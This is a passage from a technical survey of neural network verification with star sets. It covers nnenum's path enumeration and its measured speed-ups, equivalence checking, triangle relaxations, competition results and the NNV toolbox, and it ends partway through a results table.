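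Depth cannot be the main reason, since two of the networks that timed out have only one hidden layer. With 784 free inputs, the hyperplane bound is 2ⁿ for any layer of up to 784 neurons, so the input dimension no longer rules out any combinations. Each star is also much larger, because the box alone contributes 1,568 constraints and 140 neurons can add another 140, each with 784 coefficients. Stored in full, such a star takes up about 10.7 MB, some 700 times as much as one for ACAS Xu. About 36,000 of them would fit in 384 GB of memory, and 15 neurons that split every star would already produce 32,768. Storing the box as lower and upper limits reduces a star to about 0.9 MB, but three or four more neurons that split every star would bring the total memory back to the same level.

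### Walking from one region to the next

Instead of splitting the whole input set, a program can start in one linear region and move to its neighbours. Xu and colleagues describe an algorithm of this kind. It takes any point in the input set, runs the network on it and records the activation pattern. For a network with one hidden layer, it then does the following:

1. Take the next region from a queue.
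2. Flip one neuron in its pattern from on to off or the reverse.
3. If the new pattern is not among those already checked, solve an LP to see whether any input in the set has that pattern.
4. If so, add the region to the queue and to the list of regions found.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other neurons, then return to step 1 until the queue is empty.

Before searching, the algorithm uses LPs to find the neurons whose hyperplanes cut the input set, and it then flips only those neurons. The search finds every region of positive volume because the input set is convex. A straight line between points in two regions stays inside the set, and shifting its ends slightly can make it cross one hyperplane at a time, so each crossing leads to a neighbouring region that the search will find.

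With several layers, flipping a neuron also changes the inequalities of all later layers, so the new pattern may not describe a neighbouring region. Xu and colleagues therefore search layer by layer. They go through the regions of the first layer, then the regions that the second layer creates inside each of those, and so on. In the example network, a search that starts with all three neurons on and skips the preliminary check tests seven flipped patterns. Three tests find the other regions of the first layer. The other four flip the last neuron, once in each first-layer region, and this test fails only where both hidden neurons are off. The search finds the same seven regions as before.

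The search has to record which patterns it has seen, because several routes lead to the same region. It stores the queue, the patterns of all regions found and the patterns it has checked, including those that turned out to be empty. Splitting needs no such record, since the two halves of a star overlap only on their boundary. The patterns are short, however. For ACAS Xu, each entry in the list of regions takes 38 bytes. Each checked pattern takes 50 bits, and the algorithm needs the record of checked patterns only while it explores the surrounding region.

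The walk can stop at any time and return the regions found so far, which is useful when a single counterexample would settle the question. The *Reachable Polyhedral Marching* method has the same advantage. Walking saves memory, but a proof of safety still requires a visit to every region that meets the input set, unless the program can rule out many of them together. Each visit involves an LP for every neighbour not yet checked.

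## Path enumeration and the speed-ups in nnenum's exact mode

A program that splits stars layer by layer has to store all the stars of a layer at once, and it cannot check any output until it reaches the last layer. Bak and colleagues reorganized the computation as a tree search, which they call path enumeration because every output star corresponds to one activation pattern, or path. They also added several speed-ups and measured the effect of each. The resulting program is the exact mode of nnenum (short for "neural network enumeration"), a verification tool written in Python. The speed-ups either reorder the search or reduce the work per path, but they don't change the number of paths.

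### Propagation as a tree search

The algorithm keeps a waiting list. Each entry consists of a star and its position in the network, given by a layer and a neuron. At first the list contains only the input set, placed before the first layer. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Take an entry from the list.
2. If the star has passed the last layer, check whether it intersects the unsafe set. If it does, stop and report a violation. If not, discard the star and return to step 1.
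3. If the star is at the start of a layer, apply the layer's affine map.
4. Apply the ReLU of the next neuron. If the neuron is unstable, put both halves of the star back on the list. Otherwise put the one resulting star back.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds. The search always ends because each star returned to the list is one neuron further along.

The stars form a binary tree in which the root is the input set, each split creates two branches, and each leaf is an output star. A tree with P leaves has P − 1 splits, so the example network's seven output stars come from six splits. For verification, the program only has to determine whether any output is unsafe, so it can discard each leaf after checking it. A user who wants the reachable set itself would have to store the leaves.

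Bak and colleagues tested each version on a six-core laptop, using the 180 ACAS Xu instances for properties 1 to 4 with a limit of ten minutes per instance. The table gives the number of instances solved and the running times for two instances in which the property holds. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that shrinking the box without LPs replaces shrinking it with LPs.

| Version | Instances solved | Property 1, network 1-1 (s) | Property 3, network 3-2 (s) |
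|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first order | 90 | Timed out | 578 |
| Depth-first order | 124 | Timed out | 537 |
| Bounds instead of copies | 131 | 399 | 226 |
| Stored point | 147 | 166 | 117 |
| Zonotope alongside the star | 147 | 159 | 53 |
| Bounds for a whole layer at once | 152 | 129 | 40 |
| Zonotope's box shrunk with LPs | 157 | 65 | 59 |
| Zonotope's box shrunk without LPs | 166 | 50 | 36 |
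| Parallel workers | 180 | 10 | 8 |

### Depth-first order

The algorithm explores the same stars whatever order it takes them from the list. Breadth-first search takes the star that has made the least progress, so all the stars move through the network together. Tran and colleagues' layer-by-layer method is similar. Depth-first search takes the star that has made the most progress, so it follows one path to the output before starting another.

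Suppose the specification for the example network forbids y ≥ 0.9. A depth-first search that follows the "on" half at each split reaches its first output star after three splits. On that star y = 2a − 1 ranges from 0 to 1, so the search finds a violation and stops. A breadth-first search makes all six splits before it checks any output.

All 34 instances that depth-first order added were violations of property 2. When a property holds, both orders have to visit every leaf, and the running times are similar.

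Depth-first order also needs much less memory. At each split, the search follows one half and leaves the other on the list. Whenever it reaches an output, it next takes the waiting star from the deepest split. The list therefore holds only the untaken halves of splits on the current path, at most one per unstable neuron. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and a star between its hidden layers takes at most about 17 kB, so the whole list fits in about 5 MB. Storing 338,600 output stars at once could take a thousand times as much.

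### Fewer copies and fewer linear programs

Most of the work is finding out whether a neuron is unstable. The first version made two copies of the star, added xₙ ≤ 0 to one and xₙ ≥ 0 to the other, and used an LP to test whether each was empty. Bak (2020) reports in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that unnecessary copying took up most of the running time.

The program can avoid the copies by minimizing and maximizing xₙ over the original star. The star contains a point with xₙ ≤ 0 exactly when the minimum is at most 0, and a point with xₙ ≥ 0 exactly when the maximum is at least 0. Tran and colleagues had already recommended computing ranges but had not measured the benefit. Doing so cut running times roughly in half, which was not obvious in advance because the program needs only the signs of xₙ, not its exact minimum and maximum.

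LPs now took up most of the time, and the program avoids about half of them by storing one concrete point with each star. The first point is the centre of the input box, and the program applies the same affine maps and projections to the point as to the star. If xₙ > 0 at the stored point, the program only needs to minimize xₙ. If the minimum is 0 or more, the neuron is always on. If it is negative, the neuron is unstable, because xₙ is positive at the stored point. If xₙ < 0 at the stored point, the program only needs the maximum. It has to solve both LPs only when xₙ = 0 there.

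Suppose the stored point in the example network is (0.75, 0.25), where u = a + b = 1. Minimizing u gives −2 at (−1, −1), so z1 is unstable. The half where z1 is on keeps the stored point, and the half where z1 is off takes the LP's minimizer, (−1, −1). At that point v = a − b = 0, so the program must solve both LPs for z2 on that half.

The program can avoid solving an LP for some neurons by first computing a quick range from a zonotope that contains the star. The zonotope starts as the input box and goes through the same affine maps and projections as the star, but without the cuts. If the zonotope's range includes values on both sides of zero, the program uses the stored point and an LP.

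The zonotope more than halved the time for property 3 on network 3-2, but it made almost no difference for property 1 on network 1-1 and did not increase the number of instances solved. Property 1 has a much larger input box, which the search cuts into many small stars. The zonotope does not include those cuts, so at most neurons its range probably contains zero even when the star's range does not.

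The versions so far examine each neuron only when its turn comes. If the last neuron of a layer is always off over the incoming star, but ten earlier neurons split the star, the program checks the last neuron up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times, once for each piece. The next version computes the ranges of all the layer's neurons right after the affine map. A neuron that is always off or always on over a star is the same over every part of it, so the program never has to check that neuron again. It recomputes the ranges of the remaining neurons after each split, which also prevents the empty stars that out-of-date ranges can produce in Tran and colleagues' version.

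If a neuron splits, computing its range early is extra work, because the program has to compute it again for both halves. The program also has to store the ranges and copy them at every split. The net gain was modest, with five more instances solved.

### Shrinking the zonotope's box

The zonotope becomes more useful if it takes some account of the cuts. It cannot represent them exactly, but the program can narrow the range of each coefficient from −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 to lᵢ ≤ αᵢ ≤ uᵢ. The largest value of h·x over the zonotope is then

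h·c + max(l₁ h·g₁, u₁ h·g₁) + … + max(lₘ h·gₘ, uₘ h·gₘ),

and replacing each max with min gives the smallest. The star and the zonotope share the same centre and basis vectors, so the program stores those only once. The zonotope adds just the limits lᵢ and uᵢ, ten numbers for an ACAS Xu network.

One way to shrink the box is to minimize and maximize each αᵢ over the star's constraints. This gives the smallest box that contains the coefficient polytope, but it takes two LPs per coefficient after every cut.

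The other way uses only the newest constraint, f·α ≤ g, and needs no LP:

1. Find the corner v of the box where f·α is smallest. Its entry vᵢ is lᵢ if fᵢ ≥ 0 and uᵢ otherwise.
2. If f·v > g, the cut removes the whole box, so the star is empty.
3. For each i with fᵢ ≠ 0, compute vᵢ + (g − f·v)/fᵢ. If this value lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, it replaces the limit on the side opposite vᵢ.

The last step is safe because v minimizes the terms of f·α for the other coefficients, so moving αᵢ past the computed value would violate the constraint whatever values the other coefficients take.

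In the example network, the input square is the box −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. For the cut 2α₁ ≥ 1, f = (−2, 0) and g = −1. The corner v = (1, −1) gives f·v = −2, and step 3 gives 1 + 1/(−2) = 0.5. The lower limit of α₁ rises from −1 to 0.5, as the cut requires.

The quick method can miss bounds that follow only from combining cuts. For example, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0 together imply α₁ ≥ 0, but each cut alone still allows α₁ = −1, so the quick method leaves the box unchanged after both. The LPs find the bound α₁ ≥ 0, and with it the zonotope gives the last neuron's exact range of −1 to 1 instead of −3 to 1.

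The quick method still solved more instances, 166 against 157, because the LPs often took more time than they saved. For property 3 on network 3-2, shrinking the box with LPs was slower than not shrinking it. With 784 free pixels, shrinking the box this way would take 1,568 LPs after each cut.

### Parallel workers

In the last version, several workers search different parts of the tree, each with its own waiting list. They regularly share how many entries they have left. When one runs out, the others move some of their entries to a shared queue. The workers explore the same stars as a single search would, so the result is still exact.

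With 12 workers on the laptop's six cores, nnenum solved all 180 instances. The slowest, property 1 on network 4-6, took 408 seconds. When the property held and the run was long enough for start-up time not to matter, nnenum was typically about five times faster than with one worker. When the property was violated, the effect was less predictable, because it depends on which worker happens to start near a violation. For property 2, the time on network 2-7 fell from 30 seconds to 0.9, but the time on network 3-6 rose from 2 seconds to 5.

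Bak and colleagues tested larger numbers of cores on property 2 and network 4-2, which has 484,555 paths. In an earlier evaluation, every tool had run out of memory or failed to finish within 55 minutes. A single worker on the laptop took 655 seconds, or about 1.4 milliseconds per path, whereas the polyhedron method had taken 10 to 16 seconds per output polytope on four cores. A server with 48 cores finished in about 15 seconds. Doubling the number of cores roughly halved the time until all physical cores were in use.

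### Comparison with other tools in 2020

Bak and colleagues compared nnenum with three other verifiers on the same laptop:

- NNV, a MATLAB toolbox that contains the original implementation of exact star propagation.
- Marabou, the successor to Katz and colleagues' Reluplex, which builds the on/off choices into an LP solver.
- Neurify, which encloses the outputs using intervals and refines the enclosure by splitting.

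| Tool | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 180 |
| Neurify | 45 | 38 | 45 | 45 | 173 |
| Marabou | 15 | 24 | 32 | 41 | 112 |
| NNV | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 90 |

Neurify was faster on property 1, taking between 0.1 and 47 seconds per network while nnenum took between 10 and 408. The property limits the clear-of-conflict score to 1,500, but on network 1-1, for example, the score always stays below 1. A very rough enclosure is enough to prove the property there, whereas path enumeration visits every path however far the outputs are from the unsafe set. On the other three properties, nnenum was usually faster on instances that took more than about two seconds. It needs about 0.6 seconds to start Python, and in that time Neurify could finish 80 instances.

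The tools never contradicted each other. nnenum proved property 2, on which earlier results had disagreed, for networks 3-3 and 4-2, as Antal and colleagues had. It found violations in the other 34 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues had checked. Katz and colleagues had reported 35 violations, which is probably wrong because results from two separate programs contradict it, unless their encoding of the property was different.

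The remaining ACAS Xu properties apply to one network each. Property 6 covers two separate input boxes, listed as 6a and 6b. Times are in seconds, and a dash means the tool did not finish.

| Property | Network | Result | nnenum | Neurify | NNV | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1-1 | Holds | 13 | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
| 6a | 1-1 | Holds | 67 | 3 | 6,230 | 12,425 |
| 6b | 1-1 | Holds | 76 | 1 | 7,612 | 17,755 |
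| 7 | 1-9 | Violated | 5,948 | 804 | – | – |
| 8 | 2-9 | Violated | 0.7 | 64 | – | – |
| 9 | 3-3 | Holds | 88 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
| 10 | 4-5 | Holds | 12 | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

For property 7, the input set is the whole input space, and nnenum explored hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation. Even 100 million output stars of the maximum size would take up 1.5 TB, so a search this long is practical only if the program discards stars as it goes.

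Property 9 gives the clearest comparison between the two implementations of exact star propagation, NNV and nnenum. Both explored 338,600 paths, but NNV took about 140 times as long. NNV was not an especially weak baseline. The toolbox paper, *NNV* (2020), reports that NNV already solved fewer LPs than the original algorithm. For property 3 on network 3-2, NNV took 247 seconds, less than half as long as nnenum's breadth-first version.

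A fifth tool, ERAN, supported only the same property at the time. It combines zonotope approximations with mixed-integer programming and took 318 seconds. It first divided the input box into 6,300 regions, a number fixed in its code for this problem, and the measured time does not include the work of finding that number.

On property 9, exact enumeration was 32 times slower than Neurify's approximation with refinement when run in NNV, but more than four times faster when run in nnenum. Parallel workers contributed a good deal to this reversal, since on one core nnenum would probably have taken about as long as Neurify. Bak and colleagues quote the model-checking researcher Ken McMillan as saying that "you can't properly evaluate a technique without an efficient implementation."

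Urban and Miné report that the face-lattice method outperformed exact star sets on ACAS Xu, but that result depends on which star implementation it was compared with. A single ranking can mislead even when both tools are well optimized. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* notes that nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, both performed competitively on fully connected networks in the 2022 competition, yet each solved many instances that the other did not.

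Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned nnenum too closely to ACAS Xu, although they consider its networks similar to others used for control. They also ran the exact mode on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs. It worked when the perturbation was small enough, but they consider path enumeration the wrong approach for these networks because the number of paths grows too quickly. Approximation alone performed poorly on ACAS Xu, where NNV's version with a single star per layer proved only 68 of the 180 instances. nnenum later combined path enumeration with approximation, though it placed only eleventh of 13 tools in the 2026 competition.

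### Proving that two networks are equivalent

Path enumeration can also compare two networks, such as an original and its compressed replacement. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) consider two definitions of equivalence in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*. Two networks are ε-equivalent on an input set if their outputs differ by less than ε for every input in the set, and top-1 equivalent if they always give the highest score to the same class.

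Comparing the two reachable sets would not be enough. On inputs from −1 to 1, the functions x and −x have the same reachable set, but their outputs differ by 2 at x = 1. The method has to compare the outputs that come from the same input, and the coefficients of a star make this possible:

1. Push the input star through R. Each output star has constraints that describe the inputs leading to it.
2. For each of these output stars, return to the original input star, add the constraints, and push the result through T.
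3. Each output star of T now covers inputs on which both networks are affine. If R computes c + Vα there and T computes c′ + V′α, their difference is (c − c′) + (V − V′)α.
4. Use LPs to find the largest and smallest value of each entry of the difference.

The difference is also a star, with the constraints on α from the end of the second network. For top-1 equivalence, the program splits each final star by which class scores highest in R, then checks that the same class scores highest in T.

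For example, let R compute ReLU(x) and T compute ReLU(x − 0.1) for x between −1 and 1. R splits the interval at 0, and T splits the upper part again at 0.1. The difference R(x) − T(x) is 0 when x is below 0, x when x is between 0 and 0.1, and 0.1 when x is above 0.1. The networks are therefore ε-equivalent for every ε above 0.1.

The middle piece becomes very thin when two networks are almost the same, for example when one is a copy of the other with rounded weights. Such thin pieces caused problems for the LP solver, which in one case gave very different maxima for the same problem depending on what it had solved before. Teuber and colleagues therefore used an exact solver to confirm that a branch was empty before discarding it. For rounded copies, they recommend ReluDiff, which uses intervals to track the difference between two similar networks.

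They also proved that checking ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. The hardness proof takes a single-network verification problem and builds a second network that differs from the first by at least ε exactly at the inputs that satisfy all the constraints. To show that checking non-equivalence is in NP, they use an input where the networks differ as evidence, but they don't show that the number of digits in such an input is polynomially bounded. Sälzer and Lange repaired the same gap for single networks. Their repair also works here when ε limits the largest difference in any one output, with the activation patterns of both networks as evidence.

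The tool, NNEquiv, reuses parts of nnenum's code. Teuber and colleagues tested it on nine pairs of networks, four based on ACAS Xu and five that classify 8-by-8-pixel digits. With exact splitting and a zonotope to avoid LPs, the nine proofs took 54,390 seconds in total. A version that approximated first and split only where a proof failed took 2,489 seconds, and further changes reduced this to 1,553. This gap probably overstates the usual benefit, because the researchers deliberately chose input sets that were hard for the exact version.

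Much of the remaining time went into trying proofs at the wrong depth. Proofs tried too early in the tree fail, and waiting too long adds unnecessary splits. The fastest practical version started trying proofs on each path one level shallower than the previous successful proof. With the right depths known in advance, the total would have been 635 seconds. A version that always used the greatest depth needed so far took 19,191 seconds.

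MILPEquiv, an earlier tool that encodes both networks as a single mixed-integer program, was faster than NNEquiv on four of the five pairs of digit networks. On the four ACAS Xu pairs, NNEquiv took between 85 and 327 seconds, while MILPEquiv solved one in 320 seconds and reached the three-hour limit on the other three. NNEquiv's LPs were about ten times slower on the digit networks than on the ACAS Xu networks. Teuber and colleagues suspect the reason is that the digit networks have 64 inputs instead of five.

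Teuber and colleagues also compared how well the tools find inputs on which two networks disagree. Within two minutes per case, NNEquiv found one in 890 of 900 cases and MILPEquiv in 305, or 315 without its preliminary bound computation. However, they had built each input box around a point of disagreement found by random sampling, so running both networks on the centre of each box would have solved all 900 cases.

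## Approximating first and splitting only when needed

Path enumeration visits every path, even when the outputs stay far from the unsafe set. A program can often do less work by enclosing many paths in one approximate set and splitting only where that set is too large to prove the property. The nnenum tool works this way except in its exact mode.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the input x of an unstable neuron ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u. Over this range the graph of the ReLU consists of two segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three corners. Three inequalities describe it:

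y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The last one is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u).

Tran and colleagues add this triangle to a star by introducing a new coefficient β that stands for y. Substituting cᵢ + Vᵢα for x and moving the coefficients to the left gives

−β ≤ 0,
Vᵢα − β ≤ −cᵢ,
β − (u/(u − l)) Vᵢα ≤ u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l).

The program then sets entry i of the centre and row i of the basis matrix to zero, and appends a basis vector with a 1 in entry i and zeros elsewhere, so that coordinate i equals β. It treats stable neurons as the exact method does. No neuron splits the set, so each layer produces a single star.

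In the 2019 paper's pseudocode, the right-hand side of the last inequality is ul(1 − cᵢ)/(u − l), which contradicts the rule stated on the same page. For z1 in the example network, l = −2, u = 2 and cᵢ = 0, so the printed value is −1 instead of the correct 1. With −1, the constraints have no solution and the star is empty. An empty star intersects no unsafe set, so a program with this line could wrongly report a network as safe. The error is probably only in the paper's text, because the tool returned "unknown" for several networks, which it would not do if its stars were empty.

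Each unstable neuron adds one coefficient and three inequalities. An ACAS Xu star can therefore grow to 305 coefficients and 910 inequalities, compared with five and 310 for an exact star. Each LP is larger, but there is only one star, so finding all the ranges takes at most 600 LPs for the whole network.

### What the triangles prove in the example network

Both hidden neurons of the example network have inputs between −2 and 2, so the upper inequalities are

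β₁ ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1,  β₂ ≤ (a − b)/2 + 1.

Adding them gives β₁ + β₂ ≤ a + 2 ≤ 3. The last neuron's input, β₁ + β₂ − 1, ranges from −1 to 2 over the star, so this neuron is also unstable. Its triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 2.

The triangles give an upper bound of 2 on y, while the true maximum is 1 and treating z1 and z2 as independent intervals gives 3. The triangles can prove y ≤ 2.5, which intervals cannot, but they cannot prove y ≤ 1.5. The LP that finds the bound of 2 also returns an input, such as (1, 0), where the triangles allow z1 = z2 = 1.5. Running the network on this input gives z1 = z2 = 1 and y = 1, so it is not a counterexample to y ≤ 1.5.

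Errors also build up from layer to layer. The triangles for z1 and z2 widen the last neuron's range from [−1, 1] to [−1, 2], which doubles the area of its triangle. This widening can also make a stable neuron look unstable. If the last bias were −2.5 instead of −1, the last neuron would always be off, since z1 + z2 is at most 2. But the triangles allow a sum of 3, so the program would unnecessarily add a coefficient and three inequalities.

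### How much a single star can prove

Tran and colleagues compared their single star with two looser enclosures. One uses zonotopes, which enclose the ReLU's graph in a parallelogram. The other, from the verifier DeepPoly, keeps the triangle's upper inequality but only one of the two lower ones. The table shows the results for property 3 on 11 ACAS Xu networks, all of which satisfy it.

| Method | Networks proved | Time per network (s) |
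|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 4 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| One lower and one upper bound per neuron | 5 | 5.3 to 6.4 |
| Single star with triangles | 11 | 5.5 to 7.5 |
| Exact stars on 90 cores | 11 | 6.3 to 43.7 |

The approximate methods ran on one core. The times in the second row are a poor measure of DeepPoly's speed, because Tran and colleagues reimplemented it in their toolbox, and their version solves LPs to compute the ranges.

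The second lower inequality matters when a later layer combines neurons that depend on the same input. In the example network, the true minimum of z1 + z2 − a is 0, and the triangles also give 0. If each neuron has only one lower bound, either 0 or the neuron's input, the computed minimum is −1 whichever bounds are chosen.

The paper also lists five runs in which property 2 holds, and the single star proves it in two of them. Bak and colleagues later found violations of property 2 in all five of those networks, so the earlier paper probably used a different version of the property.

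A larger test was much less favourable to the single star. NNV's single-star method verified only 68 of the 180 instances for properties 1 to 4. In 45 of the 180 the property is false, so no over-approximation could prove it, and the method therefore verified about half of the remaining 135. The 68 it verified were also the easy instances, and on these it saved at most 1.9 seconds over exact enumeration. That was for property 3 on network 3-3, where the single star took 1.2 seconds and exact enumeration took 3.1.

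The single star is more useful for image networks, where exact enumeration often cannot finish. In the 2019 test on MNIST classifiers, it proved robustness to perturbations of up to 0.0101 for the 250-neuron network, compared with 0.0095 for the DeepPoly enclosure and 0.0087 for zonotopes. On the two networks with one hidden layer, all three methods gave the same result, probably because errors could not build up from one ReLU layer to the next.

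### Choosing a zonotope

A zonotope needs no LPs for its ranges, so it makes a good first attempt. To enclose the ReLU, choose a slope λ between 0 and 1. For x between l and u, the difference ReLU(x) − λx is at least 0 and at most

h = max(λ|l|, (1 − λ)u).

The output therefore lies in a band of height h above the line λx, and the zonotope needs one new generator to represent it. The band is thinnest when λ = u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side. Its area is then |l|u, twice that of the triangle.

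But the thinnest band does not always give the best bounds. The next table shows the range of the last neuron's input in the example network when z1 and z2 use the same enclosure.

| Enclosure of z1 and z2 | Height of the band | Range of the last neuron's input |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 0 (a box) | 2 | −1 to 3 |
| Slope 1/2 (the thinnest band) | 1 | −2 to 2 |
| Slope 1 | 2 | −3 to 5 |
| Triangles | – | −1 to 2 |
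| Exact sets | – | −1 to 1 |

The box gives the best lower bound of the three zonotopes because it is the only one that excludes negative outputs. The thinnest band gives the best upper bound. Both ranges are valid, so the program can intersect them to get −1 to 2, the same range the triangles give, without solving any LP. Bak writes in *nnenum*, the page that accompanies the tool's code, that the program combines three types of zonotopes with triangle stars.

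### Relaxed stars

Solving LPs for the neurons' ranges takes most of the running time in single-star analysis. A relaxed star keeps the triangles but replaces some of these LPs with quick estimates, for example from intervals or a zonotope. If an estimate shows that a neuron is stable, no LP is needed. Among the remaining neurons, the program can solve LPs for those where a tight range matters most, such as those with the largest estimated triangles, and use the estimates for the rest.

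Using estimated ranges is sound because an estimated range contains the true one, and widening the range only raises the upper side of the triangle. The two lower inequalities do not depend on l or u. In the example network, adding the ranges of z1 and z2 gives an estimate of −1 to 3 for the last neuron's input x, so the upper inequality becomes y ≤ 3(x + 1)/4. The star's other constraints still limit x to at most 2, so y is at most 2.25. This bound is looser than the 2 obtained with LPs but tighter than the 3 from intervals alone.

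NNV starts with relaxed stars on many competition benchmarks and turns to tighter methods if they fail.

### Splitting when the approximation fails

To decide every instance, a program has to combine approximation with splitting. For each unstable neuron, it can either approximate it with a triangle or split the set. Bak said in a 2020 talk, "Neither is always best." Bak's execution-guided over-approximation, also from 2020, uses a concrete run of the network to guide the choice.

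The version of nnenum described in *nnenum* (2021) tries fast approximations and splits ReLUs when they cannot prove the property. In outline, the search works as follows:

1. Take a star from the waiting list.
2. Push it through the rest of the network with the cheapest approximation. If the result misses the unsafe set, discard the star, since every path inside it is safe.
3. If the result reaches the unsafe set, try the next, more precise approximation.
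4. If all of them fail, split the star at an unstable neuron and put both halves on the list.

The program can also look for counterexamples by running the network on concrete inputs, including ones found by standard attack algorithms. The splitting search is complete because every split removes an unstable neuron from the path. In the worst case, it splits all of them, and the resulting star is exact.

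For the property y ≤ 1.5 in the example network, the triangles give the following bounds:

| Part of the input square | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 2 | Split at z1 |
| z1 off | 1 | Discard |
| z1 on | 2 | Split at z2 |
| z1 on, z2 off | 1 | Discard |
| z1 on, z2 on | 1 | Discard |

The proof takes two splits and ends with three pieces, without having to split the last neuron. Exact enumeration takes six splits and ends with seven pieces.

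The order of splits matters. Splitting the last neuron first would not help, because when that neuron is on, y equals its input, which can still reach 2 under the triangles for z1 and z2. According to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), NeVer2, another verifier that refines star sets, chooses its next neuron either from the early layers or by the area of the relaxation. Both rules would pick a hidden neuron here, because z1 and z2 come earlier and their triangles each have an area of 2, compared with 1 for the last neuron's triangle.

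### Why simple refinement can be slower

Refinement of this kind is a classic technique in software verification, but the 2021 *nnenum* paper reports that applying it directly to neural networks reduced performance. The paper attributes this to over-approximation error that compounds through the layers. Near the root of the search tree, many neurons are unstable. The early triangles widen the ranges in later layers, which makes more neurons look unstable and adds more coefficients and inequalities. The attempts near the root are therefore the least likely to succeed and among those that take the most computation.

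The program splits only after an approximation fails, and the failed attempt also saves no later work. If the approximations succeed only close to the leaves, the program does nearly all the work of exact enumeration in addition to the failed attempts. Trying zonotopes before stars reduces the wasted computation, because a failed zonotope attempt solves no LPs. Teuber and colleagues had the same problem with their equivalence checker, where starting the proofs at the right depth made a large difference.

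Link's bachelor's thesis, *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (2025), also combines approximate and exact star sets in a complete method. CEGAR, or counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, uses false counterexamples to find where the approximation is too coarse. Link cautiously concludes that the combination can be faster than exact analysis alone.

### Results and later changes

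At the first verification competition, in 2020, nnenum was the only tool to solve all 186 ACAS Xu benchmarks, each in less than ten seconds. In exact mode, property 1 on network 4-6 had taken 408 seconds on a laptop, so that proof became at least 40 times faster with the approximations and other changes, though different hardware may explain some of the gain. The time for property 7 fell from 5,948 seconds to under ten, but that property is violated, so a quicker search for counterexamples may account for much of the difference.

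The tool was also among the best on the 2020 image benchmarks, where exact enumeration would have had too many paths to explore. Later versions mostly extended it to more kinds of networks. The table covers the tool's entries in three competitions, based on the reports by Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*), Brix and colleagues, and Ladner and colleagues.

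| Year | Place | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4th of 11 | Converts max pooling into ReLU layers, which made the image network VGGNet accessible |
| 2024 | 4th of 8 | Adds propagation of one lower and one upper bound per neuron; can use the commercial LP solver Gurobi |
| 2026 | 11th of 13 | Uses less memory for convolutions; supports some residual connections |

The bounds added in 2024 work by substitution. In the example network, substituting the upper inequalities for z1 and z2 into z1 + z2 − 1 gives a + 1, so the last neuron's input is at most 2. The triangles give the same upper bound, but substitution finds it without solving an LP.

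The tool fell to 11th place partly because it couldn't handle every benchmark. In 2026 nnenum entered 12 of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, and each benchmark counts equally towards the final score, so it could earn at most half of the available points. It also ran only on CPUs, while ten of the 13 tools used machines with GPUs.

Second place went to vibecheck, a new verifier from the same university. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who both worked on nnenum's entry, built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code and entered it in every benchmark. Because vibecheck combines star sets with bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on graphics cards, its result does not show how much the star sets contributed.

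### What the program no longer computes

When an approximation closes a branch, it proves that none of the branch's outputs are unsafe, but the program never computes the exact set of those outputs. In the proof of y ≤ 1.5, the branch where z1 is off closes with a bound of 1, and the program does not determine which values of y occur there or which inputs produce them. The union of the remaining sets is an over-approximation of the reachable set, even though the answer to the verification question is exact.

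This matters when a user wants to check another property on the same inputs. The program can reuse a complete reachable set. For closed branches, it can first compare the new unsafe set with the stored approximations, but it has to reopen and further split any branch whose approximation intersects that set. In the example network, the three pieces above are enough to prove y ≤ 1.2, but to check y ≤ 0.9, the program has to search them again for a real violation.

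An exact set can also be used to measure the error of an approximation. The triangles give the example network an output range of 0 to 2, but we need the exact range, 0 to 1, to see that half of it is spurious. For this reason, Tran and colleagues argue for computing exact sets at least on small networks, since errors that are already large there are likely to grow in bigger ones.

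## The NNV toolbox and the kinds of network it covers

NNV ("neural network verification") is a MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt University that offers exact, approximate and relaxed star sets. Its developers mostly extended star sets to more kinds of network, while nnenum's developers concentrated on verifying ReLU networks quickly. NNV can compute the image of a star under any affine operation exactly. For every other operation, it has to split the star or enclose the result in a larger set.

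### Structure, inputs and modes

NNV has two modules. The computation engine loads the network and propagates sets through it. The analyzer compares the resulting sets with the specification, plots them and searches for counterexamples. Users supply the network as a MATLAB object or in ONNX, a common exchange format, and can write properties in VNN-LIB, the format used in the neural network verification competition. To analyse a control system, they also supply equations for the physical system being controlled.

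The documentation site, *NNV*, shows a short session in which the user loads a network, builds a star from the lower and upper limits of each input, chooses a mode and computes the output sets. The user then defines the unsafe outputs as a half-space, and NNV returns 1 for safe, 0 for unsafe or 2 for unknown.

Exact mode returns "safe" or "unsafe". Approximate mode at first returns only "safe" or "unknown". If the result is "unknown", the analyzer runs the network on sampled inputs to look for a real violation. In relaxed mode, the user sets the percentage of LPs to skip, and NNV selects the ones to solve either at random or by the estimated bounds, ranges or triangle areas.

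*NNV 2.0*, by Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, compares the modes on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Both properties hold for 42 of them. The times appear to be averages per network.

| Mode | Property 3 proved | Time (s) | Property 4 proved | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
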